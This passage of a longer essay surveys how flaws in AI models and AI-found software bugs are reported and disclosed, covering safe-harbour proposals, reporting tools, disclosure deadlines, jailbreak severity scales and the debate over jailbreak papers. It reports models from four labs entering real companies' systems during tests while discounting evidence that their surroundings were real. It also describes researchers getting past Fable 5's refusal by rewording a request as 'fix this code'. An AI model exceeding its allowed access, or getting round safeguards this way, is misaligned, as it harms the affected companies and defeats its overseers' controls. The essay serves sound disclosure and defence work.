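Researchers had asked for legal protection before they asked for better forms for reporting flaws. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and others published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than a hundred people signed an open letter in support. They asked AI companies for the usual safe harbour, including a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. A company's automatic systems can't tell whether someone asking a chatbot for something forbidden is a researcher, so they may suspend the account. Without an account, a researcher can't study a model that runs only on the company's computers.

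A year later Longpre and 33 co-authors followed this with *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel summarise. The paper proposed a standard report for any AI flaw, legal wording that companies could adopt, and bounties that cover safety as well as security. It also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected, including companies that build products on somebody else's model. This matters because someone who finds a flaw often can't tell from the outside which model a product uses.

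These protections depend on how a company defines security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company may offer a safe harbour for security research but exclude jailbreaks from its definition, which leaves the jailbreaker in breach of the company's terms of use.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea of a standard report into a working tool. The team first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Many AI researchers the team consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

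Suppose a customer of the pharmacy chain described earlier asks its chatbot about a repeat prescription and sees a stranger's medicines. With FLARE-AI, the report would go roughly like this:

1. The customer answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could somebody use it maliciously? Does it involve child sexual abuse material?
2. A yes to the last question ends the ordinary process, and the site directs the customer to the proper authorities, since even sending such material as evidence may be illegal. Here the answer is no.
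3. The customer fills in at least six required fields. The other questions, which bring the total to as many as 30, depend on the earlier answers.
4. The software produces a report in a format that other computers can process, and suggests recipients, such as the company that developed the model, CERT and an incident database.
5. The customer downloads the report, sends it to any or all of them, or does both.

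FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy of reports by default, partly because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. The design also lets people report a problem before anyone has decided what counts as a vulnerability. The recipients still have to decide that, and the three questions only help them sort the reports.

The team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT. Some security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, and complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. Their feedback is useful for judging the form, but it doesn't show whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. Making reporting easier could also give companies more of the unhelpful reports that managers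 of bug bounties already complain about.

### Sixty days, or a judgement

The nonprofit evaluator Transluce has tried to decide which flaws deserve the software treatment and which don't. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, a security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
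- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce will generally tell the developer about such a flaw first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making an honest effort. If the flaw may affect other systems, Transluce may warn their developers too.

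Transluce classes all other flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech, as behavioural, and decides case by case whether to give the developer any warning before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. There is little reason for an embargo if a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, because there may be no quick fix, criminals gain little from hearing about the flaw, and parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager could use the information at once.

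The test clearly includes the pharmacy's leaked prescriptions and excludes flattery. Universal jailbreaks are harder to classify. Transluce counts them as security vulnerabilities because they are so severe, but developers can usually block only the particular technique, so it is doubtful that they meet the third condition. An exception in the policy partly deals with this by letting Transluce withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when a model's weights are public and nobody can patch it.

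Under another exception, Transluce may skip the advance warning if a company offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers, which gives developers a reason to treat researchers well. But Transluce accepts that a confidentiality agreement may override the policy when it tests a model with privileged access, which is probably when it will find the most serious flaws.

Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 is that evaluators publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Deadlines for disclosing software flaws began as rules that a few hackers and one Google team set for themselves, so requiring evaluators to have such rules before they start work would be a notable change.

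### One mistake and four announcements

In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests run by the contractor Irregular. No outside finder was involved. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. The four then disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Irregular then said publicly for the first time that all four cases were part of the same issue.

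OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation, but the test computers had live internet access. Constantin argues that the separate announcements misled the public by making one supplier's faulty test environment look like a problem with the models, as if four laboratories had each lost control of one.

*Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed both its supplier and misalignment in its models, and that it changed its training as well as its security. In its own assessment, Anthropic said the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they discounted that evidence. To judge the incidents, readers needed to know about the misconfiguration, the models' behavior, and the cause that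 the four cases shared.

Nobody arranged a common publication date, as a coordinator would for a shared software flaw. Irregular was probably the only party to have seen all four cases, but it was also the supplier whose test environment was at fault. An independent coordinator could have published a single account in August, but it would have needed the right to name Irregular's clients, which a contractor seldom has.

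### A jailbreak that took a model offline

In another case, the US government restricted two models after a jailbreak, when there was no agreed way to judge how serious jailbreaks were. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with lighter safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. On 12 June the government put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect the cutoff, lost access that evening.

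Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor, though researchers at the US government's AI testing centre also judged the safeguards extremely strong.

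Soon afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Levels run from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Assessors add up scores for how much the jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Assessors may raise the final level, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it.

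This differs from CVSS, the severity score for software. Nadia's router flaw scores 7.5 regardless of what other tools attackers have. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, and would score zero today. By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored zero or close to it.

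The rule makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since an attacker gains little from jailbreaking one model if another will do the same task without a jailbreak. But if every developer used it, each could leave a jailbreak unfixed because its competitors' models were just as easy to misuse. This is another reason for someone other than the developers to assign the score.

The June suspension also gave finders a new worry. In 2026 the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who normally publishes jailbreaks, claimed to have one that works on all models but withheld it. Pliny's post mentioned unspecified "model bans", probably a reference to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Outsiders can't test a claim about a secret technique, though Inception's success on eight services makes a very general jailbreak believable. Withholding the technique keeps others from copying it, but it also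 prevents developers from blocking it unless Pliny tells them privately.

### A CERT for AI?

Parts of a CERT for AI now exist, some of them at CERT itself. Besides the note on Inception, CERT has handled a ChatGPT jailbreak called Time Bandit, according to SecurityWeek. Two CERT staff members co-wrote FLARE-AI, which can send reports into CERT's process. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information about jailbreaks under an agreement. A US executive order of June 2026 provided for a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

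Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to go further by grading jailbreaks, warning every affected developer at once, setting a limited embargo, paying finders from a fund that developers contribute to, and publishing how long each developer takes to fix flaws. The body would have to store working jailbreaks to grade them and test the fixes, so it would become the kind of target that FLARE-AI's designers avoided creating.

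So far, the system for reporting flaws in language models mostly delivers reports. CERT could deliver its note on the Inception jailbreak to seven companies but couldn't make them reply, a problem it also had with software vendors in the early 1990s. Deadlines eventually helped with those vendors because anyone could check whether a patch had arrived and worked. To check whether a jailbreak has been fixed, someone has to try the old prompts repeatedly on each new model and publish the results. At the end of 2026, the people who had found the jailbreaks still did most of this work.

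## 2026: AI-found flaws and shorter deadlines

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities much faster than people could. Many companies quickly began changing how they handled flaws, as Alspach reported in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (2026). By late November, Project Zero and Anthropic had both announced they would give up the 90-day deadline, which people reporting chatbot flaws had copied from ordinary software.

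### More reports than repairs

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
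| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

Human review is the slowest step before a report goes out. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without having the outside firms check them, so some may be false alarms.

Coopersmith's May message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), relayed the earlier figures of 1,596 reports and 97 patches. In about five months, the patched share doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the real backlog is probably somewhat smaller.

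Anthropic's reports account for a small part of the increase. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE entries by 13 November and credited less than 0.5 per cent of them to Anthropic. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the 2026 flaws to searches with AI. The research group Epoch AI is more cautious and says that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, but that there may be other causes.

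The surge may not last. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect it to level off once AI has worked through old code. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, already sees signs of a peak.

### Two finders, one flaw

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one.

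Two flaws in the networking program dnsmasq appear on both Anthropic's list of discoveries and OpenAI's, which The Hacker News (2026) printed. The two companies' models may have found them separately, though the lists alone don't prove it. VulnCheck noticed that several patches in Anthropic's records were older than Anthropic's reports, and that the company AISLE had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

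These are examples, not a rate. Anthropic says that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it has not published a figure. The effect on deadlines can still be worked out for different rates. If other people find a flaw at a steady rate of λ per day, the chance that at least one of them finds it within T days is

chance = 1 − e^(−λT)

RAND's 2017 estimate of 5.7 per cent a year gives a λ of about 0.00016. The second row below assumes that somebody else finds half of all flaws within 60 days, which makes λ equal to (ln 2)/60, or about 0.0116.

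| Rate of rediscovery | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's estimate | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Assumed rate | 29% | 41% | 50% | 65% |

Cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by about one percentage point at RAND's rate, which hardly justifies rushing a vendor. At the assumed rate, the chance falls by 35 points.

However, the second finder may be another honest researcher. If only a quarter of the finders at the assumed rate were attackers, the chance that an attacker found the flaw would be about 8 per cent in 30 days and 23 per cent in 90. Publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. If a vendor needs 80 days to write a patch whatever the deadline, there is roughly a one in five chance under a 90-day deadline that an attacker finds the flaw before the patch is ready. Under a 30-day deadline, the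 flaw is public for 50 days before the patch is ready. A shorter deadline therefore helps mainly if it makes vendors patch faster.

### Project Zero's new rule

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that Project Zero would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. The limit is now 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team has dropped both the grace period for late vendors and the extra 30 days for users to install a patch.

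In the invented case of Nadia's router, the vendor released a patch 70 days after her report, and she gave owners another 30 days to install it. Under the new 90-day rule, owners would have only 20 days. Under the 60-day rule, she would publish 10 days before the patch, and under the 30-day rule, 40 days before it.

Silvanovich argues that language models have made it more likely that several people, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw. Models also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Project Zero now treats the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero. If that is right, withholding the details after a patch hides little from attackers and may give users a false sense of safety. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

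Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also warned that staff might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they were sure to miss. The team shortened the deadline in stages to address these concerns, but staff may still fix a flaw with a publication date before a more dangerous one without a date.

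Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has exceptions. It sets a limit of seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and allows delays in rare cases where publication would cause harm on a very large scale.

### Anthropic's new rule

Anthropic followed on 16 November with changes for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, sets the old and new periods side by side:

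| Period | Old | New |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From report to publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| From an unanswered report to calling in a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| From patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old periods were based on the assumption that fixes were written at human speed and that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. The company will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards, which nobody can fix in a month. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed.

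Anthropic will still hold back technical details for 30 days after a patch, a delay that Project Zero now considers useless. Project Zero is probably right about attackers who have strong models and know how to use them. The delay may still hinder the novices Culp worried about in 2001, but they can increasingly get a model to do the difficult part.

How strictly Anthropic enforces its deadlines may matter as much as their length, as it did for Project Zero. Some of Anthropic's reports on serious flaws had already passed the 90-day limit without being published, and Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

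### Whether severity should count

Anthropic gives less serious flaws an extra 15 days, while Project Zero gives every flaw it reports the same deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. She adds that the team reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security, so it has fewer trivial ones that might need extra time.

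Rating flaws one at a time can also be misleading. A security executive whom Alspach interviewed said that AI can chain several flaws together, so a company that fixes only the highest-rated ones may leave attackers the lower-rated ones they need.

But the expected harm from a flaw depends on both how likely it is to be discovered and how much damage it can do. A maintainer with ten reports and time to fix three should start with the most damaging, and Anthropic's deadlines encourage this. Project Zero's uniform rule makes more sense for large vendors that receive carefully selected reports than for a volunteer who receives everything a model finds.

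### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI had taken the opposite approach to deadlines. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it normally set no date for publishing flaws in other people's software, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI’s New Approach to Third-Party Vulnerabilities*. In October 2026, after the work on PHP, it proposed a plan for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

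1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch. They also use AI models to look for ways around the patch and for similar flaws.
2. Some of the affected organisations get early warning. A hosting company might use the time to test a temporary defence, for example.
3. The people handling the flaw bring in governments.
4. Once they have settled on a patch and a publication plan, the maintainers warn more distributors and operators.
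5. After releasing the patch, they publish guidance and help operators install it.

The maintainers decide who learns of a flaw before it is made public. They consider an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. They would reconsider the timetable if details leaked, attackers began using the flaw, or work on the repair stalled. OpenAI asked for advice on a standard length for the embargo and did not propose one.

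Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. To use invented numbers, if 50 organisations each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

The PHP embargo lasted about two months and nearly held. Krazit (*How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026) calls much of the process a model for cooperation but says it broke down "at the moment of truth". Many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out. Even so, the embargo gave hosting and security companies time to prepare defences that they could not have built in a day.

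### What maintainers object to

Open-source maintainers did not ask for most of these reports and often have few people to handle them. In a May update quoted by longform.social, Anthropic said that several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose" of findings that maintainers have to sort into real flaws and plausible false alarms.

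AI companies have responded by offering help. Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them. In the programme's first week, Trail of Bits submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 reports to 19 projects. This help saves maintainers a good deal of work, but someone who knows the software still has to check that each change fixes the flaw without breaking anything else.

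Another objection is that hurried patches cause damage. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests rushed patching caused them. Writing for Red Hat, a Linux distributor, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed must not override a process based on people and trust. Silvanovich answers that defenders may not be the first to find a flaw, so vendors need to be ready for sudden disclosure anyway.

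Users, at least, don't need to rush to install every update, because attackers use only a small minority of published flaws. According to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had used one. Talos found that published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent. VulnCheck, which uses a different list, says that the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws had roughly doubled along with the total.

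The hardest objection to answer is that attackers read fixes as they appear. Open-source developers usually discuss a patch in public before they release it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that a website began receiving probes for one flaw about ten minutes after developers shared the fix. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that a release within a week or two would normally be reasonable. This is one maintainer's experience, and probes aren't break-ins, but a gap of two months between a public fix and its release, like the one Schoen found at WebKit, would now be very risky.

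InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's conclusion that projects need to patch and release faster. A shorter deadline does not reduce this leak unless developers also release fixes sooner after making them public, or prepare them in private.

Finders can also give attackers hints. Project Zero names the product soon after it reports a flaw, which tells attackers where to look. Anthropic instead publishes a hash of each finding, the result of the same kind of hard-to-reverse calculation that Windows used for passwords. The hash reveals neither the flaw nor the product during the embargo. When the embargo ends, anyone can hash the published details and confirm that Anthropic had not changed them.

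### An attack with no vendor to warn

Deadlines for software assume that somebody can write a patch. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind lattice cryptography, which many products rely on. Lattice cryptography depends on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments have been adopting it because quantum computers could break most older public-key systems.

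The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model produced the results, which filled four papers. Three supported the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gave a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. As a purely illustrative example, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps for a problem of size 1,024, and a quasi-polynomial one 2¹⁰⁰. Such an algorithm can be a great theoretical advance and still be far too slow to use.

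An embargo would have been hard to arrange. If the attack had broken the standards, replacing them would have taken years, and warning everyone who had to do so would have amounted to publishing the attack. Anthropic released the papers with an assessment by a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack did not break the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue switching to the new systems. Three days later the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

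The assessment was useful because a bank can't decide from a proof alone whether to change its plans. Software had checked the proofs, so the panel could concentrate on what they meant for systems in use. Publication also let other cryptographers start looking for improvements, which helps both attackers and defenders. However, no quantum computer can yet run such an attack on a real system.

Officials handled another set of discoveries differently that week. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these concerned cryptography already in use and remained unpublished. US officials urged a faster switch to the new systems because of them, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Keeping the method secret may protect users during the switch, but the engineers who have to make the switch and decide which systems to replace first can't examine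 the discoveries that prompted it.

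## Whether to publish an attack on a language model

When Anthropic published its attack on lattice cryptography, nobody had a machine that could run it, but an attack on a chatbot usually works for anyone with an account on the day it is published. Someone who finds such an attack can publish everything at once, publish after a delay, leave out some of the detail, or tell only the developer. The disclosure deadlines used for software allow time for a patch, so they don't settle which option to choose when there may be no patch.

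### Who gains more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written before chatbots were common, sets out a way to decide whether to publish a dangerous result. Publication helps both the people who would misuse the result and the people trying to stop them, so Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much each side gains.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have found the method themselves or heard of it from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't use the method, perhaps because the paper contains only an idea that takes months of work to apply. Researchers often say that a rival will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every researcher in a field could use it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

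Publishing an attack helps defenders most when they didn't know about the danger. The benefit also depends on how many people work on a fix, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be distributed. A website's owner can correct a flaw for every visitor at once. But when the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

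On this account, publication makes the most difference to attackers of middling ability, who can apply a method but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people would misuse a method. If a paper gives only the idea, 300 of them could make it work, but 50 would have found it anyway, so the paper helps 250. If the researchers also release a program that 900 could run, they help 850, so leaving out the program keeps the method from 600 people.

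Now suppose everyone has a capable language model. With its help, 800 people could turn the idea into a working program, but 300 of them would have found the method without the paper. Publishing the idea alone therefore helps 500 people. Publishing the program too would help 600, so leaving it out helps only 100 fewer people. The real numbers are unknown, but withholding code probably protects people less as models improve.

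The framework covers only security. Publication has other benefits, such as scientific progress, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### Were software's rules a poor fit?

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built their own copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common in disclosing software flaws.

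Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides relied too much on the comparison. A software patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw, and reaches users automatically. AI misuse more often exploits habits that people have good reason to keep. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice, and a program that detected fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security.

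Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about people who misuse AI, whereas when someone attacks a language model, its developer can respond. The rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities have sometimes worked well for language models, as when OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before researchers published a way to recover part of a model. But when ChatGPT revealed its training data, OpenAI could block the request without removing the cause. Shevlane and Dafoe had also asked whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system". So far, the weaknesses behind jailbreaks and prompt injections have been, so their caution was justified, though mostly for a different reason from the one they emphasised.

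One of their other expectations has held up less well. They thought that large technology companies, with their many AI researchers, would sometimes be the likeliest to discover a problem for themselves. In both of these cases, OpenAI learned of the flaw from outsiders. (It may have found others and said nothing.)

Software has also become more like AI as they described it. They assumed that maintainers could often patch a software flaw within weeks, but people now use AI to find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, and the rules for handling software flaws must now cover that backlog.

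The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is another useful test. Willison quotes Moussouris, who helped set up Microsoft's bug bounties, on what the researchers did. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones, and asked it to review the code for security issues, but the model refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

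Willison and Moussouris think it is absurd to treat this as a jailbreak, because programmers need models to fix bugs. Shevlane and Dafoe would call the knowledge transferable, because someone who knows how to repair a flaw nearly knows how to exploit it. A filter that blocks one use will therefore tend to block the other. Anthropic's later tests of weaker models also showed that attackers gained little here.

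### Openness without a patch

Hall and colleagues put more weight on the benefits of publication. They point out that a weakness exists whether or not anyone describes an attack on it, so keeping quiet leaves it for somebody else to find. A published attack also teaches other designers what to avoid, and an owner who depends on secrecy may feel safer than they are.

Their most useful example for language models is anonymised data. Companies including AOL and Netflix published records of their users' activity with the names removed, and researchers showed they could still identify people. Nobody found a general way to make anonymisation reliable, but organisations became more reluctant to publish such data, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published results reveal about any one person.

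Publishing an attack can help even when there is no patch, because people can stop relying on what failed. For example, a company that learns how easily hidden text can fool its agent can remove the agent's access to the company's bank account. Publication came too late for people whose records were already public, since nobody could recall the copies.

Hall and colleagues mainly discuss how much developers should reveal about AI systems, and they describe limits to the comparison with computer security. A full account of a model may expose its training data, because the model's behaviour depends on that data, whereas an engineer can usually publish a program's design without publishing the private data it handles. Developers also train models to score well on particular measures, and publishing a measure can make it easier to game, a problem for which Hall and colleagues know of no good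 equivalent in security. They warn against simply copying security's disclosure procedures, partly because it's harder to tell whom an AI flaw affects.

Kerckhoffs's principle relies on a secret key, which a chatbot's safeguards don't have. Anyone who knows exactly how a filter works can look for requests that it misses, and the developer can't restore its protection by changing a key. But outsiders can't test secret defences properly, as Rando and colleagues warned. A developer can reasonably use secrecy to gain time, though it gives customers no reason to believe that the defence works.

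### The dispute over jailbreak papers

The case for publishing attacks assumes that readers learn something from them. Javier Rando, who led that last paper, argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) that readers no longer learn anything from many jailbreak papers. He says researchers compete for slightly higher success rates, as they once did in image-recognition contests. For example, they know that role-play can fool a model, so they invent another fictional scenario and report a 5 per cent improvement.

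Rando compares this with research on memory overruns, the kind of mistake that let the 1988 worm into fingerd. After "Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit" explained how to exploit them, the important papers introduced new kinds of attack or defence. Academics didn't write hundreds of papers about further examples. One new attack reused code already in the computer's memory, so the attacker no longer had to supply any. One defence put the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory.

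Hackers kept writing routine exploits for memory overruns, and they could post them on the Bugtraq mailing list. Someone who finds a routine jailbreak often has no comparable place to post it, so a paper may be its only lasting public record. That is a better reason to improve the reporting channels than to fill conferences with such papers.

In a fuller version of the essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine learning conference, Rando would still like to see papers that break a model or defence that somebody claims is robust, reveal a new kind of weakness, or examine a new kind of product, such as an agent. Getting past a patch with a small change to an old attack isn't enough, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

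The main objection is that only new attacks can show whether a defence works. Rando's rules would allow a study like Nasr and colleagues', which tested claims of robustness and broke twelve defences, but they would discourage many of the smaller papers through which people learn to do such work. Some of Rando's colleagues made this point, and Rando largely agrees, but would prefer people to learn on more promising problems. Others said researchers are bad at judging their own work and tend to think theirs is the paper worth writing. Rando accepts that too, and recommends asking outsiders before starting.

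The first automated jailbreaks, published in 2023, show what a really new attack can contribute. The researchers who published them thought it unclear whether developers could ever fully patch models against them. When Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT, it worked, so publication gave everyone a working attack at once. It also gave researchers a test that, according to Rando, they still used in 2025 in preference to its slightly improved successors.

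Rando has the better case on small improvements. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a higher success rate may reflect more attempts rather than a better method. An attack that isn't new can still be worth publishing if it disproves a claim that people rely on.

### What conferences ask of authors

Security conferences increasingly ask authors to explain their decisions about whether to publish an attack. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses 99 calls for papers and 20 interviews to trace how four leading conferences developed their ethics rules. Early debates concerned researchers who wanted to infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Later controversies included an experiment in which researchers deliberately submitted vulnerable code to Linux without its developers' consent.

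In 2025 the USENIX Security Symposium made an ethics section compulsory. More than 20 per cent of submissions failed in the first round, mostly because they lacked one. Several people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues warned that too many rules would encourage authors to have a language model write the section. Ben Stock, one of Hantke's co-authors, was also a chair of the 2026 symposium, so the team knew the problem as organisers as well as researchers.

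USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 symposium, relaxed the rule. It refers authors to the more detailed guidelines in the *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2026 symposium. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has somewhat different requirements for 2027.

| | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics statement | Strongly encouraged | Required, but authors may enter "None" |
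| Telling those who can fix a flaw | As soon as the authors find it, unless they can justify waiting (2026 guidelines) | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
| Code and data | Authors must share them or explain why they can't | Strongly encouraged |

Both conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The USENIX guidelines also say that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. At the IEEE symposium, a committee examines papers that reviewers flag, and the symposium expects anyone who develops a new kind of attack to discuss how people could misuse it.

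Machine learning conferences have influenced these rules too. The IEEE symposium requires authors who use or study generative AI to explain why. The policy is based on one from SaTML, the conference on secure machine learning. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics have required authors to disclose flaws since 2025.

These rules leave most of the decision to authors and reviewers, unlike the voluntary scheme under which some cryptographers sent papers to the NSA. They require authors to notify the developer, but they don't require anyone to fix the flaw. An author can comply by e-mailing a developer that never answers, and must still decide how much of the attack to print. USENIX's rule on code helps a little with that decision, because it lets authors show a program to reviewers in confidence and keep it from the public if releasing it would help attackers.

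### A jailbreak that a filter can block

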